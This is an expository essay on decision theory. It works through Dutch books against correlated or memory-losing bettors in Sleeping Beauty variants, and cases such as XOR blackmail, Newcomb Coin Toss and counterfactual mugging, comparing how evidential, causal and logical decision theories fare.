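An agent might acquire the double count without calculating it. A commenter on Christiano's argument considers reinforcement learners, programs that become more likely to repeat whatever they did before receiving a reward. Suppose 100 identical learners each have a calculator, and each receives their combined winnings as its reward. They also make the same random experiments, so learners in the same position always act alike. In each round, someone randomly picks either the learners who saw "true" or those who saw "false" and offers only that group the bet on its reading.

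Half the time, the offer goes to the 99 learners whose calculators are right. If they bet, the group wins $99, and each of them receives a reward of $99. The other half of the time, the offer goes to the one learner whose calculator is wrong. If it bets, the group loses $1,000, and only that learner receives a penalty. For any single learner, betting brings a reward of $99 in 99% of cases and a penalty of $1,000 in 1%, an average of +$88. The commenter therefore expects all of them to learn to bet, even though the group loses an average of about $450 a round. If each learner's reward were only its own winnings, betting would bring it an average of −$9.01, and it would learn to refuse.

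## Pairs of bets that guarantee a loss to correlated bettors

The calculator bet costs the copies money only on average, but a bookie can make the loss certain by also trading with them before they look at their calculators. Suppose he first offers every copy a bet that loses $5 if X is true and wins $5.10 if it is false. Each copy still gives X a probability of 50%, so the bet is worth $0.05 to her and she accepts. Those whose calculators then show "true" also take the original bet, risking $1,000 to win $1. If exactly 1% of the calculators go wrong, the average results per copy are:

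| | X true | X false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before looking | −$5.00 | +$5.10 |
| Bet after reading "true" | +$0.99 | −$10.00 |
| Total | −$4.01 | −$4.90 |

The first bet slightly favours the copies, but the bookie offers it because it moves part of their loss from the case where X is false to the case where X is true. He can do the same with any bet that has an expected loss for the group before the evidence arrives, provided the members will accept it afterwards and will trade on each outcome at their original odds.

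### Sleeping Beauty in coloured rooms

Dutch books of this kind come from the debate about Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Christopher Hitchcock published one in 2004 against halfers, who still give heads a probability of 1/2 when they wake. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that loses $15 on heads and wins $15 on tails. At each waking, she takes another that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. A halfer considers both bets fair, and a few extra cents would make her want them. But she loses $5 whether the coin lands heads (−15 + 10) or tails (+15 − 20).

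This doesn't work against a halfer who follows EDT, as Conitzer explains. If the coin landed tails, she expects to make the same choice at both wakings, so the waking bet is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $20 = −$5 to her and she refuses it. In 2010 Briggs proved that evidential halfers and causal thirders are safe from Dutch books, and constructed one against evidential thirders. Its Sunday bet wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and its waking bet loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. The thirder gives tails a probability of 2/3 and expects to win the waking bet twice if the coin landed tails, so she considers it fair. Again, she loses $5 overall whichever way the coin lands.

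Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Conitzer drops that assumption. In his version, the experimenters always wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday, the bookie sells Beauty a bet for $20 that pays $42 if the second coin shows "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, but not in a grey one, he sells her another bet for $24 that pays $33 if the second coin shows "opposite".

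| | Second coin shows "grey" | Second coin shows "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | +$22 | −$20 |
| Monday | −$24 | +$9 |
| Tuesday | no bet | +$9 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

The Sunday bet is worth 0.5 × $22 − 0.5 × $20 = $1, so she accepts it whichever theory she follows. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. It may be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. These are equally likely, so she gives "opposite" a probability of 2/3. Halfers and thirders agree about this, because she wakes twice whatever the coins show. A CDT agent counts only the present bet:

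2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2.

He refuses. An EDT agent has no reason to treat white rooms and black rooms differently, so she takes her choice in one as strong evidence of her choice in the other. She counts both bets:

2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = +$4.

She accepts, and she accepts in a black room for the same reason. On Sunday, the policy of accepting at every opportunity had an expected value of 0.5 × $18 − 0.5 × $24 = −$3. Adding the $1 she expected from the first bet gives a total of −$2.

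In market terms, she buys 33 shares in "opposite" at about $0.73 each. Each share is worth $0.67, but she would pay up to $0.80, and the bookie can build a Dutch book at any price between those two values.

The bookie doesn't need to know anything that Beauty doesn't. Conitzer considers this essential, because a bookie who already knows the results can take money from anyone. For instance, a bookie could sell a causal thirder a $15 bet on Sunday that pays $30 on heads, then on Monday only, sell her a $20 bet that pays $30 on tails. She would lose $5 either way. But he has to know that it is Monday, and if she knew his plan, she could infer the day from the offer. She would then lower her probability for tails to 1/2 and refuse. In the coloured rooms, the bookie can go to sleep, wake and forget along with her, using only the colour of the room to decide what to offer, and she can still lose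 even if she knows his whole strategy in advance.

### Two bettors with one account

Conitzer also gives a version without memory loss. Two bettors, White and Black, reason alike and share an account whose total both want to maximise. The experimenters wake only White with probability 1/4, only Black with probability 1/4, and both with probability 1/2. The bettors wake in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each takes half of the first bet on Sunday, and anyone who wakes on Monday can take the second bet.

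| | Only White wakes | Both wake | Only Black wakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White's Sunday bet | +$11 | −$10 | +$11 |
| Black's Sunday bet | +$11 | −$10 | +$11 |
| White's Monday bet | −$24 | +$9 | no bet |
| Black's Monday bet | no bet | +$9 | −$24 |
| Shared account | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

When White wakes, she assigns probability 2/3 to Black being awake too. If she follows EDT, she expects Black to do whatever she does, so the Monday bet looks worth $4 to the account, just as it did to Beauty. Black reasons the same way. A single bookie who dealt with both would know more than either bettor, because he would see whether both were awake. Conitzer therefore uses two bookies, who also share an account and each deal with only one bettor.

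Two traders at a firm could face the same bets without being put to sleep. Suppose each watches a different source for a signal, and receiving it corresponds to waking. Before the sources report, each trader buys 21 shares in "exactly one of us will get a signal" at about $0.48. Afterwards, each trader who got a signal buys 33 shares in "we both got one" at about $0.73. If the traders could talk before placing the second order, they would know whether to buy those shares, and the bookies' scheme would fail.

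### Proving half of a statement

In a May 2026 comment on Christiano's post about the calculator bet, Finnveden added a Dutch book to his example about mathematical proofs. In that example, X is the claim that two unrelated statements, each 50% likely, are both true. A trader and her colleague each try to prove one of the statements, and each succeeds if her statement is true. The bookie offers each of them one bet before she tries and a second if she succeeds.

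| One trader's results | X true | Only her statement true | Her statement false |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | −$1.00 | +$1.10 | $0 |
| Second bet | +$0.70 | −$1.20 | no bet |
| Total | −$0.30 | −$0.10 | $0 |

Before she tries, the first two columns each have a probability of 1/4. The first bet is therefore worth

0.25 × $1.10 − 0.25 × $1.00 = $0.025

to her alone and twice that to the pair, so she accepts. Once she has a proof, she gives X a probability of 1/2. Her own second bet would then be worth 0.5 × $0.70 − 0.5 × $1.20 = −$0.25. But if X is true, her colleague has also found a proof and will make the same bet. An EDT trader who cares about their combined winnings counts $1.40 in that case:

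0.5 × $1.40 − 0.5 × $1.20 = +$0.10.

She accepts again.

A trader whose statement is false breaks even on these bets, and the pair breaks even if both statements are false, so the bets don't meet the definition of a sure loss. The bookie can fix this by charging each trader $0.02 for the first bet, whatever happens. Each trader still values that bet at half a cent to herself and one cent to the pair, so she accepts. She now loses $0.32 if both statements are true, $0.12 if only hers is, and $0.02 if hers is false. The pair loses $0.64 if both statements are true, $0.14 if one is, and $0.04 if neither is. Any fee below $0.025 would also work.

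A reply to Finnveden notes that this is nearly the same Dutch book as the one against White and Black. Finding a proof corresponds to waking up, and X corresponds to both bettors being awake. The reply also suggests replacing the two statements with claims about physical constants and the proofs with decisive measurements, which doesn't change the sums. In a separate comment, Finnveden writes that Conitzer's Dutch book shows more clearly that EDT shouldn't be combined with any updating on empirical evidence, but he is unsure about logical updates. The bets on proofs extend the problem to logical updates.

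### What the bookie needs

Updating does no harm by itself, and the usual Dutch book argument about evidence favours it. If an agent plans to revise her probabilities by any rule other than conditioning on what she learns, a bookie can guarantee her a loss by trading with her before and after she learns it. Schwarz's *Self-locating belief and diachronic Dutch Books* cites a 1973 proof by Paul Teller that conditioning keeps an agent safe from such books when her beliefs and evidence are about the world in general, not her own place in it. A trader who conditions on a proof and then counts only her own bet refuses Finnveden's second offer. She loses only if she conditions and also counts the bets of others whose evidence depends on the same facts.

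The bookie also needs Beauty to think that bettors with different evidence are likely to choose as she does. She could avoid the guaranteed loss by holding that her choice in a white room is no evidence about her choices in black rooms. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. Someone who sees Kim being kind to the person on her left would expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless they knew of some reason for a difference. Evidence that separate parts of Beauty's brain decide in white and black rooms might be such a reason. But a critic of EDT needs only one case where the bets guarantee a loss, and can stipulate that the colour doesn't influence how she decides.

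She doesn't have to be certain that the choices match, either. Suppose that accepting in a white room raises the probability that she accepts in a black one by s. Accepting is then better than refusing by

2/3 × (1 + s) × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = $6s − $2,

so she accepts whenever s is above 1/3.

If White values a dollar that Black wins at m times a dollar of her own, s × m replaces s in the formula. Even if their choices are perfectly correlated, she refuses if she gives Black's winnings less than a third of the weight of her own. Finnveden's bets work only if s × m is above about 0.71, but a bookie can lower that threshold by accepting a smaller profit. If he sells Beauty the shares in "opposite" at $0.68 instead of $0.73, she buys them when s × m is above about 0.06, and he still guarantees himself a profit, though a much smaller one. So in principle a bookie can exploit bettors with any positive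 correlation and any shared interest, though he would earn very little if the correlation were weak.

LDT doesn't remove these ingredients, so whether the agent loses depends on the variant. An agent using timeless decision theory, which updates before choosing, takes a sure loss in the calculator version, where all the copies who bet have read the same word. In Conitzer's version, White and Black have different inputs, so the result depends on the agent's counterfactuals. If supposing that her decision procedure accepts on "white" also changes what it does on "black", she loses to the bookies. If she treats the two outputs as separate, she refuses the Monday bet. No general definition of logical counterfactuals settles which treatment is right, but it would be odd to treat the outputs as separate when the procedure ignores colour.

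An updateless LDT agent accepts the first bet in each book and refuses the second. Before either trader looks for a proof, the policy of taking Finnveden's second bet after finding one is worth

0.25 × $1.40 − 0.5 × $1.20 = −$0.25

to the pair. The first probability is the chance that both statements are true, and the second is the chance that exactly one is. She therefore keeps the first bet, which is worth a cent to the pair after the fee, and turns down the second. She would still bet on X after finding a proof, but only at even odds or better. Her refusal doesn't depend on counting her colleague. If she counts only herself, the policy is worth 0.25 × $0.70 − 0.25 × $1.20 = −$0.125.

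She can refuse Finnveden's second offer only by choosing as she would have before she knew the proof, when her statement still had a 50% chance of being false. An agent who is updateless about observations but updates on each theorem she proves would refuse the second bet in the coloured rooms but accept it here.

### Causal bettors, thirders and halfers

Causal thirders, like updateless agents, can avoid a guaranteed loss. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) asks what a person's bets can reveal about her beliefs about her place in the world, such as which day it is. He proves that a causal thirder gets the highest possible average payout, judged from Sunday, in every "additive" game. In these games, Beauty's choices don't affect how often she wakes or what she sees, and each choice changes her total payout by a fixed amount, whatever she does at her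 other wakings. Separate bets at fixed prices meet these conditions.

The proof depends on how a thirder assigns probabilities. Among the wakings that look the same to her, she weights each one by the Sunday probability of the coin results that produce it. If heads leads to one such waking and tails to two, all three have equal weight. The Sunday value of a policy is a sum over wakings with these same weights. For each kind of waking, the value she assigns to an act is therefore its contribution to the Sunday total multiplied by a constant, so the same act maximises both. Since the contributions from different kinds of waking don't interact, choosing the best act for each kind gives the best total. In the white room, for example, the second bet is worth −$2 to her. The white room has a 3/4 chance of appearing at some point, so accepting there costs $1.50 as judged from Sunday. Accepting in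 black rooms costs another $1.50, which gives the $3 loss found earlier.

So no set of additive bets can guarantee her a loss. A set that loses in every outcome has a negative average payoff, and she could get zero by declining. Hitchcock's bets, however, do guarantee a loss to a causal halfer.

| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Loses to Hitchcock's bets | Safe when bets are additive |
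| EDT, updating first | Safe if every waking looks the same, but loses in the coloured rooms | Loses to Briggs's bets and in the coloured rooms |

*The Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a bettor who reinvests her winnings and wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible. She uses the Kelly criterion, a formula for the fraction of wealth to stake. A thirder who bets this way is immune to Dutch books, while a halfer is vulnerable in similar circumstances.

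The causal thirder can lose when the bets are not additive. In Conitzer's Three Awakenings, which involves no coin, Beauty wakes three times, without memory, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice, and $100 if three times. Suppose she is sure that her choices at the other two wakings match each other. If both are Left, pressing Right raises her prize from $200 to $300. If both are Right, it raises her prize from nothing to $100. A CDT agent with this belief therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, when she could have had $200 by always pressing Left.

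So far she has only missed out on a gain, but subtracting $200 from every prize gives her a sure loss. If she never presses Right, she now gets $0, as if she had declined a bet. The other prizes become +$100, −$200 and −$100. Pressing Right still looks $100 better at each waking, so she presses it three times and loses $100, whatever probabilities she assigns to which day it is. An EDT or LDT agent who expects to choose alike at all three wakings compares $0 for Left with −$100 for Right and presses Left.

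Conitzer concludes from such examples that earning the most money is an unreliable test of whether someone's probabilities are right. He adds a coin toss to Three Awakenings, with a 1% chance of replacing the prizes with $100 for each press of Left. A causal Beauty who mistakes the 1% for 99% will press Left and earn more on average than one with correct beliefs.

Zhang (a physicist at Oxford) defends the halfers in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) by arguing that CDT is at fault in Hitchcock's Dutch book. If today is Monday, Tuesday's choice hasn't happened yet, and Zhang doubts that Beauty should treat it as fixed the way CDT treats the contents of Newcomb's boxes. If tails led to 100 wakings instead of two, a causal halfer would keep accepting the bet and lose more each time, while an evidential halfer would refuse it. Zhang also denies that a causal halfer must lose, because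 the halfer can foresee the loss and refuse to take part in the experiment, or demand that it stop when she first hears about the waking bet.

Refusing to take part saves her money, but it means choosing in advance a policy that rejects the later bet. Anyone can escape a Dutch book that way, so it doesn't show that the causal halfer's way of evaluating each bet is sound. The evidential halfer doesn't need this precaution against Hitchcock's bets, but she does need it in the coloured rooms, or if the experimenters show her coloured paper. Suppose they use Hitchcock's original pattern of wakings, and a die decides whether Beauty sees red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday or the reverse. Zhang accepts that a halfer who sees red gives heads a probability of 1/3 and tails 2/3, while maintaining that her probability for heads is 1/2 before she takes the colour into account. If the halfer also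 counts the bet she would make on seeing blue, Conitzer's $24 bet, with "tails" in place of "opposite", looks worth $4 to her. Combined with the Sunday bet, it costs her $2 whatever happens.

### Whether any one bettor is irrational

A sure loss to a group doesn't usually mean that one of its members has made a mistake. Suppose two partners share an account, and one gives rain a 70% probability while the other gives it 40%. A bookie sells the first a rain share at $0.65 and buys one from the second at $0.45. Together the partners lose $0.20 whether or not it rains, although each expected to profit. They may have different evidence, and the bookie has exploited only their failure to talk to each other. In 1991, David Christensen compared such pairs of people with a single person whose beliefs change over time.

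Rational players in a prisoner's dilemma can also end up with a result that is worse for both. Conitzer replies that those players want different things, whereas White and Black want exactly the same thing. They also start with the same beliefs, so on Sunday they could agree how to respond to anything they might see the next day. He still regards the case against a group as less well established than the case against a single person, and thinks some scepticism is warranted.

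The bets also differ from the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who defects gains something for herself whatever the other player does. By White's own probabilities, her Monday bet takes $2 from the shared account on average if Black's choice stays the same, whether that choice is to accept or refuse. She accepts only because she also counts Black's $9 as part of what accepting brings. The loss therefore isn't simply a failure to coordinate, since either of them could have improved the account's expected balance by refusing alone. In Three Awakenings, by contrast, each press of Right adds $100 to what Beauty would otherwise get, and she loses because she presses it at every waking. An evidentialist would answer that White can't refuse alone, because Black reasons as she does, but the pair would keep its money if both refused.

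Whether each bettor is individually sure to lose also depends on how the bookie writes the first bet. White gains $11 if only Black wakes and loses $13 or $1 otherwise, so only the account suffers a sure loss. In Finnveden's version with the $0.02 fee, which uses proofs instead of waking, each trader loses in every case. The bookie could guarantee White a loss in the waking case too, by making her Sunday bet void unless she wakes and having it win $21 if she wakes alone and lose $10 if both wake. That bet is worth 0.25 × $21 − 0.5 × $10 = $0.25 to her on Sunday, so the bookie could charge a $0.10 fee, which would make the loss certain.

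DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* gives the same defence here as for the calculator bet. It argues that Beauty should commit on Sunday to taking only the first bet if she can, but that if she can't, she makes no mistake by taking the second when she wakes, even though the two together lose money. Schwarz's *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* also argues that being vulnerable to a Dutch book doesn't make Beauty irrational, at least if she is a halfer.

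DiGiovanni's defence is harder to maintain here than for the calculator bet alone, which the trader might never have had the chance to consider before seeing her display. In a Dutch book, the bookmaker has to trade with her before the evidence arrives, and she can then work out what the whole set of bets will cost. If she can't bind herself, he doesn't need the first bet. On Sunday, she expects to lose $3 on the waking bets, so she would pay him $2 to withdraw them. She would then be $2 poorer whatever the coins showed, as the CDT buyer was when he paid to cancel the sale of the boxes.

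Firms can often bind their traders, for example by forbidding purchases above a certain price or by requiring a second signature. A trader who follows DiGiovanni's advice would welcome such a rule on Sunday but want an exemption on Monday. An updateless trader would follow the same policy without the rule.

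## How messages and signals change what a trader will pay

Unlike the evidence in the bets on proofs and coloured rooms, much of the evidence on a market comes from people with an interest in the trader. Analysts publish tips, rivals post orders, and a blackmailer may write a letter. If the sender decides what to send partly by predicting how the trader will respond, the message can make her response look connected to an event she cannot influence.

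### A letter about a scandal

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market and has invested in a company whose chief executive may have to resign over a rumoured scandal. The agent gives the scandal a probability of 0.4%, and would lose $150 million if it is real. A researcher known for her honesty has the agent's source code and can predict its responses perfectly. She has also found out whether the scandal is real. She sends the agent a letter if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent will pay her $100 million on receiving the letter. The letter explains this rule and asks for the money. Philosophers now call the case XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two".

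| The agent's policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | Letter comes, loses $100 million | No letter, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse if the letter comes | No letter, loses nothing | Letter comes, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

The scandal is equally likely under both policies, so the $99.6 million difference is the average amount the researcher collects from an agent that pays.

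An EDT agent pays because, once the letter has arrived, paying would mean no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing would mean a scandal and a loss of $150 million. A CDT agent refuses because paying can't undo a scandal and costs $100 million whether or not there is one. An LDT agent that chooses its policy from the prior compares the two averages in the table and also refuses.

The EDT agent loses money in expectation, but not in every case. If the scandal is real, the agent gets no letter and loses the same $150 million as an agent that refuses. The researcher also knows something the agent doesn't, so this isn't a Dutch book by the strict standard Conitzer uses for Sleeping Beauty.

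She also needs to be a very good predictor. If she is right with probability r, an agent that refuses gets the letter either because there is a scandal and she predicted correctly, or because there is none and she made a mistake. EDT recommends paying $100 million only if refusing would make the scandal about two thirds likely, which requires

0.004 × r > 2 × 0.996 × (1 − r),

or an accuracy of about 99.8%. With a 90% accurate researcher, an agent that refuses the letter gives the scandal a probability of only 3.5%. But she could simply ask for less. An EDT agent would still pay her up to about $5.2 million, and if she asked for $5 million she would collect an average of about $4.5 million.

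An LDT agent that updates on the letter before choosing also refuses, as long as it holds the scandal fixed while it considers its options. That seems right, since the letter depends on a prediction of the agent but the scandal doesn't. But if the agent first supposes that its procedure outputs "pay" and only then takes the letter into account, it has to conclude that there is no scandal, and it pays for the same reason as the EDT agent. An agent that chooses its policy from the prior avoids this problem, because it treats the letter's arrival as something its policy affects.

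An agent that refuses to pay can still use the letter to trade. Suppose a share paying $1 if the chief executive resigns trades at $0.004. An agent that will refuse knows from the letter that the scandal is real, so the share is worth $1 to it. The share is worth nothing to an agent that will pay, because that agent knows from the letter that there is no scandal. An LDT agent should therefore keep its $100 million, buy the shares and sell its stock in the company if it can still find a buyer.

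### Paying for better news

The philosopher David Lewis charged EDT with "managing the news", which means choosing acts because they are good signs rather than because they do good. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Newcomb's problem is a poor test of this charge, since FDT also takes one box, for other reasons. They offer a case without an expert predictor, in which captors toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds, and a light flashes in each. The flash is red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and otherwise green. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is also red. He forgets the first round before the second, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice on seeing red.

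John sees a red light. If he doesn't pay the dollar, he is 90% sure he will be tortured. If he does pay, this may be the second round and he may have rigged the light himself, so red is weaker evidence of tails. If he weights each possibility by how many red flashes he would see, as a thirder does in the Sleeping Beauty problem, paying lowers his probability of torture to about 87%. Under EDT, he should then pay if he fears torture enough. Under CDT and FDT, he should keep the dollar, because the coin has already landed and nothing he does will affect whether he is tortured.

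The result depends on how John forms his beliefs. If he is a halfer who learns only that he sees red at least once, his probability of torture is about 84% whether or not he pays, so EDT doesn't recommend paying either. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this view of evidence would defeat their argument, though it has some strange consequences.

An EDT agent may also pay to avoid information. Suppose she can look inside box B before choosing in Newcomb's problem. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and she expects to leave with $101,000. If she doesn't look, she will take only box B and expects $900,000. Wells calculates in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that she would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking. FDT agents have no such motive. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that these agents never expect information to hurt them, because they respond to it the way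 they would have committed in advance to respond.

But even after paying a small fee, the EDT agent does better in this problem than a CDT agent, who looks and usually finds an empty box. A causalist can reply that the predictor gives the two agents different opportunities. Wells therefore looked for a problem in which everyone has the same opportunities and EDT still does worse.

### Newcomb Coin Toss

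A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent must take the box, either for free or by "buying" it for $3,000, which gets her nothing extra. After the coin has landed, a predictor forecasts whether she will buy the box and sets a light as follows.

| | Predicted "take it for free" | Predicted "buy" |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | On | On or off at random |
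| Invoice in the box | On or off at random | Off |

The agent can look at the light at no cost before she decides, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking. If the predictor is always right, EDT values her options like this:

| | Buy | Take for free |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| After seeing the light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Without looking | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

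If the light is on and she buys, the box must contain the cheque, because the light is always off when the box contains the invoice and she was predicted to buy. If she takes the box for free, it has a one in three chance of containing the invoice. Buying therefore looks $333 better, even after the $3,000 price, and it looks better by the same amount if the light is off.

Buying can look better whether the light is on or off and still be worse overall, because it changes how often the light is on. The light is on three quarters of the time for an agent who takes the box for free, but only one quarter of the time for one who buys. Once an EDT agent has looked, she no longer takes this into account. Before looking, she foresees that she would then buy, so she pays the $2,000 and takes the box for free, losing an average of $1,000. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free whether the light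 is on or off, and gains an average of $1,000.

Wells shows that the result also holds if the predictor is 99% reliable. With these prices, it holds as long as her reliability is above about 97%.

An LDT agent who chooses her policy in advance can ignore most of this. The coin fixes the contents of the box, which are worth $1,000 on average whatever she does. If her policy leads her to buy with probability b, it is worth

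$1,000 − b × $3,000,

minus another $2,000 if she pays to avoid the light. Her best policy is never to buy and never to pay the fee, so she makes $1,000, like the CDT agent.

An LDT agent who updates first also makes $1,000 if she treats the coin's result as settled. After seeing the light, she may think the cheque more or less likely, but buying the box still costs $3,000 and doesn't change what is in it. If she supposes that her procedure outputs "buy" and reinterprets the light on that assumption, she gets the same numbers as the EDT agent and loses money. The letter poses the same danger because both signals depend on a prediction of the agent and on a fact she can't affect. Once she has seen either signal, her choice becomes evidence about that fact.

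Evidentialists have replied that the loss arises only because the agent can't bind herself to look at the light and then take the box for free. Wells answers that the CDT agent can't bind himself either, yet he doesn't lose money. According to Weatherson, Ahmed objects instead that the two agents have different evidence at the first stage, because each knows which theory they will follow at the second. Weatherson replies that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where the CDT agent expects an empty box and the EDT agent expects a full one. If this difference excuses EDT's losses here, evidentialists can't count the CDT agent's smaller payoff in Newcomb's problem against CDT. Weatherson's reply seems right. An EDT agent who chose a policy from her prior would also keep the $2,000, so the loss comes from combining EDT with updating.

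### Orders that give away what a trader knows

In Weatherson's own example, the message goes the other way, from the player to a demon who has predicted her strategy. The player sees how a fair coin landed and announces "Up" or "Down", and the demon then guesses how the coin landed.

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
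| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends "Up". After tails, EDT recommends "Down". The demon will have foreseen this and will interpret it correctly, so the EDT player gets 44. If she were the kind of player who also says "Up" after tails, the demon would have to guess at random, and she would average only 34 after tails. But because she says "Down" after tails, "Up" reveals heads, and she gets only 40 after heads. Her overall average is therefore 42, while a player who always says "Up" averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

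Some versions of CDT also recommend always saying "Up", but not because the big prize is 400. They would recommend it even if the prize were only 50, which is too small to make hiding the coin worthwhile. An LDT agent who chooses a policy compares the average payoffs, so she always says "Up" if the big prize is above 60 and otherwise reveals the coin. An LDT agent who updates first considers only what follows from her output after tails, so she says "Down" and averages 42.

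That is a forgone gain rather than exploitation, but traders face a similar problem. If a well-informed fund sells only when it has bad news, others can infer bad news from its sell orders and good news from their absence. The fund may do better by sometimes placing an order that looks unprofitable on its own, so that its other orders reveal less.

### Paying after the bet has lost

So far, the agent who chooses a policy has only had to give up small amounts. Sometimes she has to pay for a bet she can already see she has lost. In counterfactual mugging, she hands over $100 when a coin lands heads because the predictor would have paid her $10,000 after tails if it expected her to pay after heads. With a perfect predictor, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average and refusing is worth nothing. Paying is still the better policy if the predictor is more than 50.5% accurate.

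Nesov introduced the case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) and ruled out the easy reasons for paying. The agent hears about the deal only after the coin has landed, so she can't commit in advance. She will never meet the predictor again. If she might, even a CDT agent could have a reason to pay (LessWrong Wiki, *Counterfactual mugging*). The coin is also deterministic, so she can't justify paying on the grounds that a copy of her in a parallel world gets the $10,000.

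A commenter gives a more familiar version. A lottery has two $100 tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. You aren't at home, so a neighbour buys one for you, and it loses. He then asks you for $100. Many people would pay him, although the ticket is already worthless. They might do so partly out of friendship and the hope of future favours, which Nesov's version excludes.

Threats create the opposite problem, because the losing policy is to pay. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who can release a computer virus that will cost both her and a trading agent at least $150 million, unless the agent sends her $100 million within a day. She releases it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT and EDT agents pay because $100 million is less than $150 million, and so does an LDT agent that updates on the release before choosing what to do. An agent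 that chooses its policy from the prior refuses. If the researcher predicts the agent's response correctly with probability r, paying costs an average of r × $100 million and refusing costs (1 − r) × $150 million, so refusing is better when r is above 60%.

A CDT agent would commit to refusing to pay before the researcher obtains its code, but not afterwards, as with the scan in Newcomb's problem. By then it may expect the virus to come anyway, in which case committing to refuse would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to avoid committing.

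### Schwarz's objection

The refusing agent does badly if the researcher makes a mistake and releases the virus anyway. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, considers such outcomes a reason to reject FDT. In his example, someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay but not infallible, and the victim knows he will never face anything like this again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. FDT tells him to refuse because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, but he is already being blackmailed and can't choose to avoid that.

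If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, FDT advises refusing only when the blackmailer makes fewer than about one mistake in a million predictions. If the blackmailer is right 99% of the time, refusing costs an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, while paying costs an average of 99 cents. An agent who chose her policy from the prior would then pay the dollar.

The objection still applies when the predictor is good enough. In William MacAskill's case Bomb, which the essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* also uses against FDT, the agent can take the left box for free or the right box for $100. A predictor put a bomb in the left box if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion, and she has left a note saying the bomb is in the left box. Under FDT, the agent takes the left box and burns to death. Judged from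 the prior, this is the better policy for any agent who values their own life at less than $10²⁶.

The usual reply is that taking the left box is the better policy, because agents who would take it almost never find a bomb in it and they save $100. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents when averaged over a population, but he doesn't think this settles which choice is rational. He prefers to ask which theory does better across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. Once the blackmailer has made her demand, the person who pays does better than the person who refuses.

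A trader's expected loss is also an average over many runs, and it accounts for the threats that nobody makes because she would refuse. By that measure, neither an LDT agent who refuses to pay for the virus nor one who pays after heads has been exploited. The betting results can't show whether the average also determines what is rational in the moment.

In one variation on the mugging, always paying is better whichever way the coin lands, not just on average. A perfect predictor asks for $100 after either result, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the other result. An agent who always pays makes $9,900 either way. A CDT agent treats his answer to the other result as fixed, so he keeps his $100 and gets nothing more. An agent who always pays would be richer in the branch the CDT agent is actually in, so the CDT agent can't defend refusing as the best he can do in that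 branch.

Some defenders of FDT add that the agent can't be sure she is the real person rather than the predictor's simulation. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He also points out that a CDT agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to giving in can resist blackmail. Such pride would work for a trader facing threats, though it wouldn't make the trader take one box in Newcomb's problem.

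### Which prior?

The essay *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* discusses where the 0.5 in the mugging calculation comes from. The agent hears of the deal only after the coin has landed, so she must take the 0.5 from a point of view she never held before then.

Her choice can depend on how far back that point of view lies. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin toss with whether the millionth digit of pi is even. If the agent's prior already includes the answer, there is no other branch in which she could win, so she refuses to pay. If her prior treats the digit as unknown, she pays, even if she has since calculated it. Updateless decision theory has no rule for which facts the prior should leave out. The same question came up with Finnveden's bets on proofs, where the updateless trader kept her money only by choosing as she would have before finding her proof.

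The prior also includes predictors she will never meet. One commenter on Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse the mugging. Suppose the agent will meet either No-mega, with probability p, or the original predictor. The policy of paying is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so she should pay only if p is below about 33%. If her prior made the two equally likely, she would refuse to pay the original predictor even after meeting it and knowing that No-mega had not appeared.

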